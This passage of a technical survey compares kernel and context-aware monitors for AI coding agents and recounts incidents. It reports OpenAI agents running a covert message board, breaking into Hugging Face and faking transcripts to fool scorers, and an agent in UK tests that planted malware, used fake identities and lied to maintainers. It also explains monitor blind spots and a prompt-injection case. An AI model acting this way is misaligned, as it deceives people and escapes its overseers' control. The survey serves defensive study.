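ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool calls with 32 rules loaded, and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the added time stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during any of these measurements.

Cui and colleagues measured a much higher overhead when they compared ActPlane with ContractWarden. On programs that did little except open and read files, ActPlane's overhead was 33 to 61% in a virtual machine and 137 to 179% on a fast physical computer. These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that opening a file took 0.6 microseconds normally and 13.4 with 100 rules loaded. A program that opens files constantly will slow down a lot, but an agent will slow down less because it spends most of its time waiting for the model.

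The same comparison included the 19 security properties that Cui and colleagues had used to test ContractWarden. ActPlane passed 9, partly passed 4, failed 3, did not support 2 and behaved differently on 1. Most of the shortfalls arose because ActPlane did not check certain operations or treated directories and rule updates differently. Cui and colleagues ran each test on ActPlane only once and chose the properties to match their own system's aims, so they present the result as a comparison of coverage, not a ranking. The result does suggest that a label system is limited by how completely it lists the ways data can move.

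### Labels that record without blocking

A monitor can also use labels only to trace where things came from. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as ContractWarden, describes such a system, which cannot block anything. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark through child processes and files, much as ActPlane spreads its labels. It waits until a read or write has succeeded, so failed operations do not create false links.

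Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when its marked child ends, whether or not any data passed between them. ContractWarden does not restrict a parent when its restricted child ends, and one of its 19 tests checks this. The difference makes sense because an unnecessary link in Agent-Warden's record wastes only a few minutes of an investigator's time, but ContractWarden could stop the agent from working by restricting it unnecessarily.

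In the main test, a script started by the agent wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program on the same computer later read it. The harness's own log ended with the agent's actions, but Agent-Warden connected the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. It added between 0.2 and 3.5% to the running time. The test shows that the rules work as designed on one prepared example, but not how many false links they would create over a week of real work. Agent-Warden also doesn't cover several ways Linux programs exchange data, and its marks do not survive a restart.

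A label that means only "the agent was involved" may not help much if the agent has been running all day. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each new request to the model its own label, so an investigator can trace an event to the exchange that led to it. In one of its two case studies, an agent set up a scheduled job that opened an outside connection an hour later. The agent had already finished by then, and the scheduler that ran the job was not its child process, but the label on the script linked the job to the agent.

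AgentLoupe has to limit how far these labels spread, or every request in a long session would appear to have caused every later event. When the user sends a new request, AgentLoupe starts a new label and links it to the old one instead of merging them. This keeps the records readable but requires a judgement about where one cause ends and another begins. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a real connection.

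### Proving that a monitor matches its rule

Unlike ActPlane and Agent-Warden, a system called BPFence comes with a proof that its kernel code does what its rules describe, given in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026). Each rule has an exact mathematical meaning, and BPFence translates it into a small state machine that runs in the kernel.

Galletta's main example is an intruder who reads a private key for the remote-login system SSH, connects to another machine and then runs a program. All three steps are ordinary by themselves. BPFence keeps two facts about each process:

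$$
\begin{aligned}
K &= \text{the process has read an SSH key} \\
C &= \text{the process has connected over SSH since } K \text{ became true}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the process tries to start a program while $C$ is true, BPFence kills the process. Seccomp filters, SELinux and AppArmor cannot express this rule because they keep no record of what the process did earlier.

BPFence also checks whether the kernel can carry out a rule's response. It rejects any rule that would block an event the kernel can only observe. Rules about deadlines, such as one requiring a process to close every file within five seconds, can only raise an alarm, because there is no operation to block when the deadline passes. Without these checks, an administrator might rely on a rule that the kernel cannot enforce.

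The proof shows that BPFence raises an alarm whenever a run breaks the rule, and only then, provided the kernel delivers every relevant event. Galletta describes this as having no false positives, but legitimate programs can also break the rule. A tool that installs software on a company's servers might read an SSH key, connect and start a program dozens of times a day, and BPFence would kill it each time. In seven case studies, BPFence stopped or reported every simulated attack and left a similar harmless program alone. The studies used prepared programs, not AI agents, so they provide little evidence of how many legitimate runs would match such rules.

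BPFence also differs from ActPlane in what it tracks. Its facts belong to a process or a container rather than to data, so they don't follow information through a file to an unrelated process. Galletta leaves data-flow tracking to future work. BPFence's basic history facts never reset while the process exists, so they can express "the tests have run" but not "the tests have run since the last edit". Noninterference is necessarily out of scope because BPFence examines one run at a time. Its overhead is similar to that of the other systems. On a web server, it reduced requests handled per second by 5.5%.

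### Acts A to D with memory

A monitor can block acts A and B without tracking earlier events, because running the forbidden scanner and reading the cloud credentials are each a single event it can refuse. Labels could add some protection if another program had copied the credentials into the project.

Labels should help most with Act C, since a "secret" label on the test settings would stop git from pushing them. But like ContractWarden's no_egress setting, the label can also block a legitimate bug fix.

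Whether it does depends on how the monitor treats test results. The agent runs the tests, the tests read the settings, and the results return to the harness, which then edits the code. If the monitor carries labels through the test results, the corrected code is labelled "secret" and the agent cannot push it. If it doesn't, it allows the push, but it would also allow one where the agent had learned the key from the results and written it into the code. The two instructions at the start of this section therefore conflict in this project, because one requires the agent to run the tests before it commits and the other stops it from pushing what it commits afterwards.

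Declassification could resolve the conflict if a trustworthy person or program read a particular commit and confirmed that it did not contain the key, but the label could only ensure that the commit was read.

Labels can't detect Act D. The same agent writes the correct login check and the flawed one, to the same file, after reading the same material, so both versions carry the same labels. A rule about order can require a test run or a reviewer's approval before the code leaves the machine, but it can't ensure that the tests or the reviewer will catch the flaw. If someone finds it later, the records that Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe keep would help identify what else the agent changed in the same session.

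## Harm carried in the content of permitted actions

Acts C and D are examples of content-level misuse, in which the policy allows the operation but the harm lies in what the agent writes, sends or asks for. File contents were relevant to 38% of the policies in Zheng and colleagues' survey, and content was central to several serious incidents in 2025 and 2026. The organisations involved have explained how they noticed these incidents.

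### Where the harm can lie

Content-level misuse can take at least four forms, which give the controls different things to work with:

| Where the harm lies | What a path rule matches | What an access rule matches | What a system-call record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to an allowed service | An approved program, such as git | A readable file and an allowed connection | The time and size of each transfer |
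| Text or code in an allowed file | An approved editor, or nothing | A writable file | The file and the number of bytes |
| A message to a person | An approved browser or mail program | An allowed connection | The time and size of each transfer |
| The purpose of a series of ordinary steps | Several approved programs | Several allowed requests | The order and timing of the steps |

The size of the data an agent sends to an allowed service can help reveal a large theft but may miss a small one. A stolen database might make a push hundreds of times larger than usual, but the test key in act C is probably only a few dozen characters long. Even a monitor that copied every byte of web traffic passed to the kernel would normally collect unreadable data, because programs encrypt the traffic first.

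Harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to write, as in act D, may do nothing until somebody runs it on another machine months later. The rest of the agent's run can look normal.

The wording of a message to a person also may not show whether it is harmful. An agent might write to a colleague, "I've tested this change, please approve it," which is harmless if the agent ran the tests and a lie if it didn't. A record of program starts could help by showing whether the test runner ever started. But the harm comes from the colleague's decision to approve the change, which may leave no trace on the agent's computer.

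Sometimes no single file or message contains anything objectionable. An agent might list the largest files in a project because the user wants to free disk space, or because it is choosing what to steal. The sequence of system calls could be the same in both cases.

### The message board in OpenAI's package repository

OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for about two months before they broke into Hugging Face. They ran in separate containers. OpenAI let them install software from Artifactory, an internal package repository, so they would not need to contact public registries directly. Many shared the same Artifactory credentials.

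According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the board began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents came across notes like this and began to write their own. They posted with the credentials OpenAI had given them and did not exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI had not intended the repository for this use, but its controls allowed it, so posting a note was a permitted execution.

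The board grew much larger in July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Despite many attempts, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They asked for help, shared ways to cheat and divided up work, and one agent sent others hundreds of assignments. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often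 unreliable, so their breakdown of the messages by topic is less certain than the total.

Path and access rules would probably not have flagged the posts, because posting a note and installing a package both involve contacting the same allowed repository. A system-call record might have shown that some agents contacted it unusually often, but an agent that only read the board would have been harder to distinguish from one searching for a package. These are inferences from how the controls work. Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the messages and the agents' transcripts, so their findings do not show what a kernel monitor would have detected.

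The break-in was a different kind of failure because none of the agents' actions in it were permitted executions. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a flaw in the repository software to reach the internet, and a month later some had gained administrator rights over the software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

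The board still contributed to the attack. On 10 July an agent that was not supposed to be able to reach the internet found 14 working Hugging Face credentials there and posted them for the other agents. The post was an ordinary use of the repository. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 60% of the board's messages and files concerned it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack.

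### What OpenAI noticed before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to act on what its agents were doing, three of them before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing, by Green's account |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, which is a search for services that accept network connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
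| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the repository unavailable | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the repository offline and removed the shared credentials from new runs |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked the activity to the break-in |

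Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI made the connection four days after its victim went public.

All three automated alerts concerned side effects of the agents' activity, not the messages. Better detection of the messages might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders already knew agents were using the repository as a message board and the test continued anyway. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or did not appreciate its significance. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

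OpenAI also claims that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not extend to confirming it.

The agents' transcripts were not completely reliable either. Some agents experimented with making one command appear in place of another, in case an automated scorer read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. A kernel record of program starts could expose such a substitution, unless the agent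 had taken control of the machine that kept the record.

### False identities and an open-source maintainer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was running 122 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. The agents did not need to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

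In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is high, but the task was hard and the conditions were unusual. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

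The most serious case lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). The agent found a public software project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It submitted a change containing malicious code. It also researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created false identities to pressure them.

When another user warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review that found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that it would not look coordinated. A system-call record would contain the pause but not the reason for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in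 UK cyber test* adds that the agent quietly replaced the malicious code with a new version while publicly claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake.

A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It is unsure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" in its reasoning, according to iTnews, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

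This run involved all four forms of content-level misuse. The agent wrote malicious code, sent it to a service it was allowed to use, and lied to people about it. Its research on the maintainers was harmless by itself, since anyone who wants to contribute to a project might look up who runs it.

AISI's monitoring caught the activity on the morning of 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Neither the lies nor the code triggered the alert. Staff began to review the run within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the tests and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI says the alert came from general security monitoring after the fact, not from a monitor designed to follow the tests as they ran. AISI then reviewed all the runs with automated scans of the transcripts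 and expert reading.

AISI does not report what a kernel monitor would have recorded. It would presumably have recorded a browser or script making many web connections, which is also what an agent does when it looks for tools to download. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, this alert would probably not have fired.

### AI tools that an attacker used to look for secrets

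In August 2025, malware gave AI tools a harmful request to carry out. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is an account of the attack by the team behind Nx, a build tool for software projects that developers install about six million times a week. On 26 August, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software.

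Installing one of these packages started a script that searched the computer for sensitive data. The script tried to use AI command-line tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public repository through GitHub's command-line program. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, a copy of GitHub's security advisory, adds that the repository appeared under the victim's account.

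Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* explains that the script started the AI tools with their permission checks turned off and asked them to list cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and similar files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* treats this as a development of living off the land, in which attackers use software already on the victim's machine. The attack also made each AI tool a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. Strumpflohner says only that the script attempted to use the tools, which leaves open how often they complied.

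A path or hash rule would have accepted the AI tools and GitHub's program because they were all genuine. An access rule could have done much better, because login keys and wallets are stored in fairly predictable locations outside any project. A policy like the coding agent's would have blocked the tools from reading them, as in act B, but would not have protected secrets inside the project. A system-call record might have contained an unusually broad search of the user's files, but backup programs and search indexers also read widely.

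The published accounts don't report what monitors on the victims' computers recorded, so they provide no direct evidence on these points. Strumpflohner attributes the discovery to a missing provenance signature, which would have confirmed where the package was built. But npm did not require a signature, so the packages installed normally.

Strumpflohner says the malicious packages were available for four hours. That matches the advisory's times for the main package, but two related packages stayed up for nearly 12 hours, until the next morning. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data at 9:05 UTC, about ten and a half hours after the first malicious version appeared. An alarm on the victims' machines could have been useful during that time.

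### Whether narrower permissions would have been enough

One could object that the problem in these cases was poor configuration. If the agents had had only the access they needed, the content of their actions might never have mattered.

Willison's criticism is mostly right in AISI's case. He was surprised that the institute ran such agents without any network restrictions, but not that they then attacked real targets. The agents needed to download tools, but they didn't need to open accounts or send email. A proxy that allowed downloads only from approved sites would probably have prevented the episode. AISI largely accepts the criticism. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and it now plans to grant internet access only when someone can justify it.

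Narrower permissions would also have prevented much of the harm from the Nx packages by keeping the script and the AI tools away from login keys and wallets. But few developers restrict permissions this way, and a script that runs during installation normally has the same access to files as the developer who started it.

OpenAI's experience gives the objection less support, because OpenAI narrowed its agents' permissions and a new message board still appeared. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to the repository. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the board appeared the next day. Wijk and colleagues say that agents could post on it with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. After the break-in, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and eventually removed Artifactory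 from that environment.

Giving each agent its own package store would probably have been a less drastic solution. This narrower permission would still have let agents install software, but without a shared place to leave notes. Someone had to recognise that a package repository could be used to communicate, though, to think of this solution.

The system also has to enforce the narrow policy. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment supplied by the security firm Irregular gave it access. OpenAI reported a similar failure when Irregular tested its models. In these cases, the operators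 had chosen the narrower permission and wrongly believed it was in force.

The public record probably makes narrower permissions look more effective than they are. The test environments and developers' computers in these cases gave software unusually broad access, so there was a lot of access to remove. The incidents were also discovered partly through side effects, such as a crashed repository, Tor traffic or a missing signature. Misuse by a tightly restricted agent is less likely to have such side effects, so it is less likely to become public.

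Some jobs require permissions that an agent could misuse. If a user asks an agent to contribute to an open-source project, the agent has to submit code to the code host and answer reviewers' questions. An administrator could restrict it to one account and one project, which would prevent it from posting a fake review under another name. The agent could still submit malicious code and deny that anything was wrong with it, and a maintainer would have to read the code to find out.

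## Monitors that also read content and context

A program could do some of the maintainer's reading, but it would need more than the text to determine which version of the login check was right. Developers have tried giving monitors the agent's conversation with its model, the user's task or the finished work. They have also tried giving the agent narrower tools, so there is less to judge. Each approach makes up for something a kernel record lacks but has its own drawbacks and errors.

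### Joining the conversation to the kernel record

Elastic's analysts could not tell whether a developer had asked Claude Code to open a tunnel. The answer was probably in the conversation between the user and the model, which is encrypted as it crosses the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that captures such conversations and links them to kernel events.

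Programs commonly leave encryption to a shared library such as OpenSSL. They pass unencrypted text to one of its functions for sending and get decrypted text back from another. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to both functions, so it can copy prompts before encryption and responses after decryption without changing the agent. Responses arrive in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles.

Other eBPF programs record program starts, opened files and connections. From these, AgentSight builds a tree of the agent's process and everything it started, and it discards events from the rest of the machine. It links a model's response to later events in three ways:

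- The process that caused the event belongs to the agent's tree.
- The event followed the response within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the arguments of a system call.

AgentSight then gives the combined record to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

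In the main case study, a user asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In the other two case studies, which concerned efficiency, one agent kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents wasted time waiting for access to the same files.

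The main case study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence that it detects harm done through permitted actions, because a policy that allowed only the code host and the package registry would have refused the connection. Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the second model would flag a harmless build. They measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three tasks (range 0.4 to 4.9%). However, they ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and the largest slowdown was about one second on a 23-second task, which variation in the model's response time could explain. The second model runs alongside the agent without making it wait, so its warning may come after the harm.

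Capturing decrypted traffic also creates a privacy problem, which the paper does not analyse. The conversation can contain source code, passwords and personal messages. AgentSight stores a second copy of all this, and if another company hosts the analyst model, that company receives a copy too. The analyst model may also read the planted text that misled the agent, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether that text could mislead the model too.

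For act D, the captured conversation contains the flawed function because the model wrote it. The record therefore differs from the record of a correct fix, and a good enough analyst could notice. For act C, the conversation helps only if the key passed through the model, because a program can move data between files without the model receiving it.

### Actions that depend on context

An agent that reads customer records and then sends an email might be leaking the records or doing what the user asked. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that evaluate such actions before they happen. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are always forbidden, but whether others are allowed depends on context. A policy might normally allow email but block a message to an outsider just after the agent has read customer data. It might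 normally block deletions but allow one after the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. If the context isn't enough to decide whether to allow an action, the system suspends the action until it has more information.

The system judges each action together with the context accumulated so far, which grows at every step:

$$C_n = C_{n-1} \cup \{a_n, o_n, \delta_n\}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latest action, $o_n$ is its output, and $\delta_n$ contains signals derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data or an estimate of how far the agent has strayed from the original request.

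Errico argues from design rather than experiment that kernel monitoring alone cannot make these context-dependent decisions, because system calls do not carry the necessary information. The argument is convincing for the user's request, which a record of opened files and connections does not contain. It goes too far in including combinations of actions, since ActPlane and BPFence both enforce rules about sequences from inside the kernel. AgentSight also uses eBPF to obtain the conversation itself. The limit therefore depends more on which events a monitor records than on whether it runs in the kernel.

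### Rules for each purpose

A model could judge every action against the user's task, but that would be slow, and the model's standards might vary. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write rules for the same functions several times. The average similarity between the sets of rules was only 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

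Their system, CSAgent, has a model write the rules once, before any agent runs, so that developers can correct them. The model reads the documentation for each function, predicts why a user might want to use it, and writes separate rules for each purpose. Before deleting a file, for example, CSAgent might apply one of these rules:

- If the user wants to clean up temporary files, the file must be old and in a temporary directory.
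- If the user wants to remove a particular file, the user must have named it, and it must not be critical to the system.

When a request arrives, a model identifies the user's purpose while the agent starts planning. CSAgent then checks each action with ordinary code. It allows function $f$ for purpose $i$ only if the current context $c$ satisfies every rule in the policy $P_f(i)$:

$$\text{allow}(f,i,c) \iff \forall r \in P_f(i):\ r(c) = \text{true}.$$

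Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on agents that used application functions (AgentDojo), a command line (AgentBench) and Android apps (AndroidWorld):

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Additional text for models to process |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.97% | 34% |
| AgentBench | 0.11% | 200% |
| AndroidWorld | 1.21% | 7% |

Without protection, 47.18% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, so this is a large improvement. The AgentBench and AndroidWorld results are less informative because the researchers created those attacks by pairing a user's request with an action that did not match it. Real harmful actions often match the request well.

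CSAgent reduced task completion by an average of 9.33% and added 6.83% to running time. Both effects were much larger on AgentDojo, where running time rose by 48% and the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. The experiment ended a task at the first refusal, so completion might fall less if a user could step in.

The model can also misread the user's purpose and select the wrong rules. Gong and colleagues expect such mistakes to block an action more often than they allow a harmful one. They also prove that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action, but they define a safe action as one that satisfies CSAgent's rules, so the proof does not rule out harm from a bad rule. They attribute the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo to content safety, which CSAgent does not aim to address. Act D falls under the same exclusion, because a rule that checks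 whether the user asked for a change to the login module would allow both the correct and the flawed versions.

### Where each part of an action came from

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, takes up the confused deputy's problem of mixed sources. A test log can properly tell an agent which file failed, but it should not be able to tell the agent that a reviewer has approved the fix. Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) therefore requires three kinds of authority before it runs a tool call:

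- **Field authority.** Each important argument, such as a file path or a recipient, must come from a trusted source or from a validated extract that the policy accepts for that argument. A path taken from a log can fill the path argument but not the approval argument.
- **Effect authority.** If the call carries a patch or a command, a validator must approve its exact effect. For a patch, this covers the starting version of the project and the contents of each changed file before and after.
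- **Invocation authority.** A single-use permission must cover the call itself, so that planted text cannot make the agent repeat it.

CXI ties all three to one description of the action, and any later change to the action invalidates the approval. When another company hosts the model, CXI keeps sources apart by using separate model calls. One call reads the untrusted text, and others then fill in the important arguments using only trusted information and validated extracts.

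In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without the required authority. The agents completed the task safely in 231 episodes. Of the rest, 73 failed because CXI could not parse the model's output, and 61 failed because the proposed effect lacked authority. In the remaining 35, CXI authorised and ran a change that did not complete the task. Santos-Grueiro explicitly excludes the quality of an authorised patch from CXI's guarantee.

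The patch validator rejects some recognisable dangers, including changes that write secrets or turn off a project's automated checks. It could stop act C if it recognised the key. For act D, CXI would ensure the project received exactly the patch the validator had approved, including the 999.

### A model that rules on each command

Anthropic uses a model to judge tool calls in Claude Code's "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Leaving these out prevents the agent from talking the judge into a bad decision and keeps most planted text away from it. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has blocked:

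| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, which makes the system usable, but it also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The false positive rate per call is low, but if errors were independent, a session with 100 such calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one mistaken block. These blocks are tolerable because the agent can usually try another method.

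An independent paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how much the agent might do. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The researchers chose hard cases, so these figures don't estimate performance in ordinary work, but they suggest that Anthropic's 17% depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want.

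The paper traces part of the high miss rate to unmonitored file edits. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the judge, since people can review those edits later through version control. Act D therefore never reaches the judge. Act C might reach it, but the default rules exempt pushes to the branch the agent is working on. By August 2026 the judge also checked whether a push was going to a public, private or trusted destination. That check would help if the agent published the team's code by mistake, but in act C the destination is the team's own code host.

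### Inspecting the work before it takes effect

Code review is the most direct check on act D. If people will review the agent's edits later, much depends on how well they or their tools do it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, 2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave eight AI models each change along with the rest of the code, and counted a flaw as found only if the model explained its cause.

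The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but explained the flaw wrongly. Such a report could still lead a person to the right file, but they might then fix the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues do not give a false positive rate, because a report that doesn't match the known flaw might describe another real one.

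Using several models as reviewers helps less than one might hope, because some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, whichever company made it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends combining different models, partly because a model may overlook the kind of mistake that its own family tends to make. In Yang and colleagues' test of eight models on 265 flaws, the top four each found about three quarters of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, those four together would have missed about $0.25^4 \times 265 \approx 1$ flaw, but all eight together missed 23.

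Human programmers introduced these flaws by accident. An agent that wanted to hide a flaw might make it harder to find, but the change from 365 to 999 is much simpler than most of the flaws in the test. Review can find real problems that people have overlooked. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a review tool examined past changes to real projects and confirmed twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five of them.

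A test that checks whether may_log_in(True, 400) returns False could catch act D more reliably, if somebody had written it, because the flawed function returns True. But the coding agent may edit any file in the project, including its tests, so the decisive tests should be stored somewhere it can't write.

Act C suits an automatic check better. A secret scanner can search each commit for the test key before the commit leaves the machine. A clean scan could justify removing the "secret" label from that commit. The scanner catches only secrets it recognises, and harmless test data that resembles a key may trigger false alarms.

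The last option is to ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue lowered the testers' refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

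Anthropic has a stake in this result, and testers working on somebody else's code had less at stake than developers working on their own. A careful expert would presumably do much better. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. But they reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A team would probably benefit more from carefully reviewing the finished change once than from approving every command that led to it.

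### Replacing a general tool with a narrow operation

With a shell and a network connection, an agent can do almost anything on the code host that its credentials allow. A team could instead provide a single operation, "open a pull request in this repository", which proposes a change for others to review. The agent would supply the code, a title and a description. Software outside the sandbox would choose the repository and the account, hold the credentials and open the pull request.

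This means the policy no longer has to cover many harmful acts. The agent could not push straight to the main branch, publish the code elsewhere or open a second account to praise its own work, as the agent in AISI's test did. Errico similarly recommends credentials that cover only one operation, since a tool for scheduling meetings should not be able to read a company's email. CXI applies the idea to commands. The model can choose a purpose from a fixed list and supply validated values, and trusted code then writes the command.

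Gong and colleagues note that an agent limited to purpose-built functions behaves more predictably but can do only what somebody has built a function for, whereas a command line gives it a vast range of existing programs. A coding agent without a general way to run programs could not investigate an unfamiliar failure. Users also tend to loosen restrictions that get in their way. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had given Claude Code standing permission to run some shell commands, and many of these permissions let an interpreter such as Python run any code.

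Each narrow operation also needs a careful definition. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 operations with 149 fields in total. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including natural-language approvals and payloads that the policy had wrongly treated as harmless data. The audit found no remaining blockers after he revised the policies, but he warns that policies written by others would need their own review.

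Even if an agent can only submit pull requests, the code in them can contain the test key or the flawed login check. This restriction does make inspection easier, because all the agent's work leaves through one place in a readable form.

### The programs that a tool call starts

Joos and Pradel's validate_patch test and ActPlane's experiment both showed that a monitor reading only tool calls misses what a program does after it starts. Errico notes that a gateway for tool calls does not cover shell commands, direct web requests or local file access. He recommends the kernel as a backstop because it is the hardest of his proposed enforcement points to bypass.

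The kernel also makes the other checks compulsory. CXI's guarantee applies only to actions that pass through its gate, so other controls must block every other route to the same effect, as access rules and network restrictions can. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends that users continue to run the agent in an isolated environment. For detection, King and colleagues' results on familiar attacks support combining kernel and application records.

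For the coding agent, the kernel could block every direct connection to the code host and leave the pull-request operation as the only way to deliver work. The software that performs this operation could then scan the commit in act C and reject it if it contained the key. Ordinary bug fixes would still be accepted. The scanner would have to run outside the sandbox, where the agent could not alter it.

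In act D, the same software could run the protected tests and then hold the change for review. The kernel would prevent the agent from delivering the change by another route. If no test tried an expired password, the outcome would depend on the reviewer. Even the best model in Yang and colleagues' test missed more than a fifth of the real flaws.
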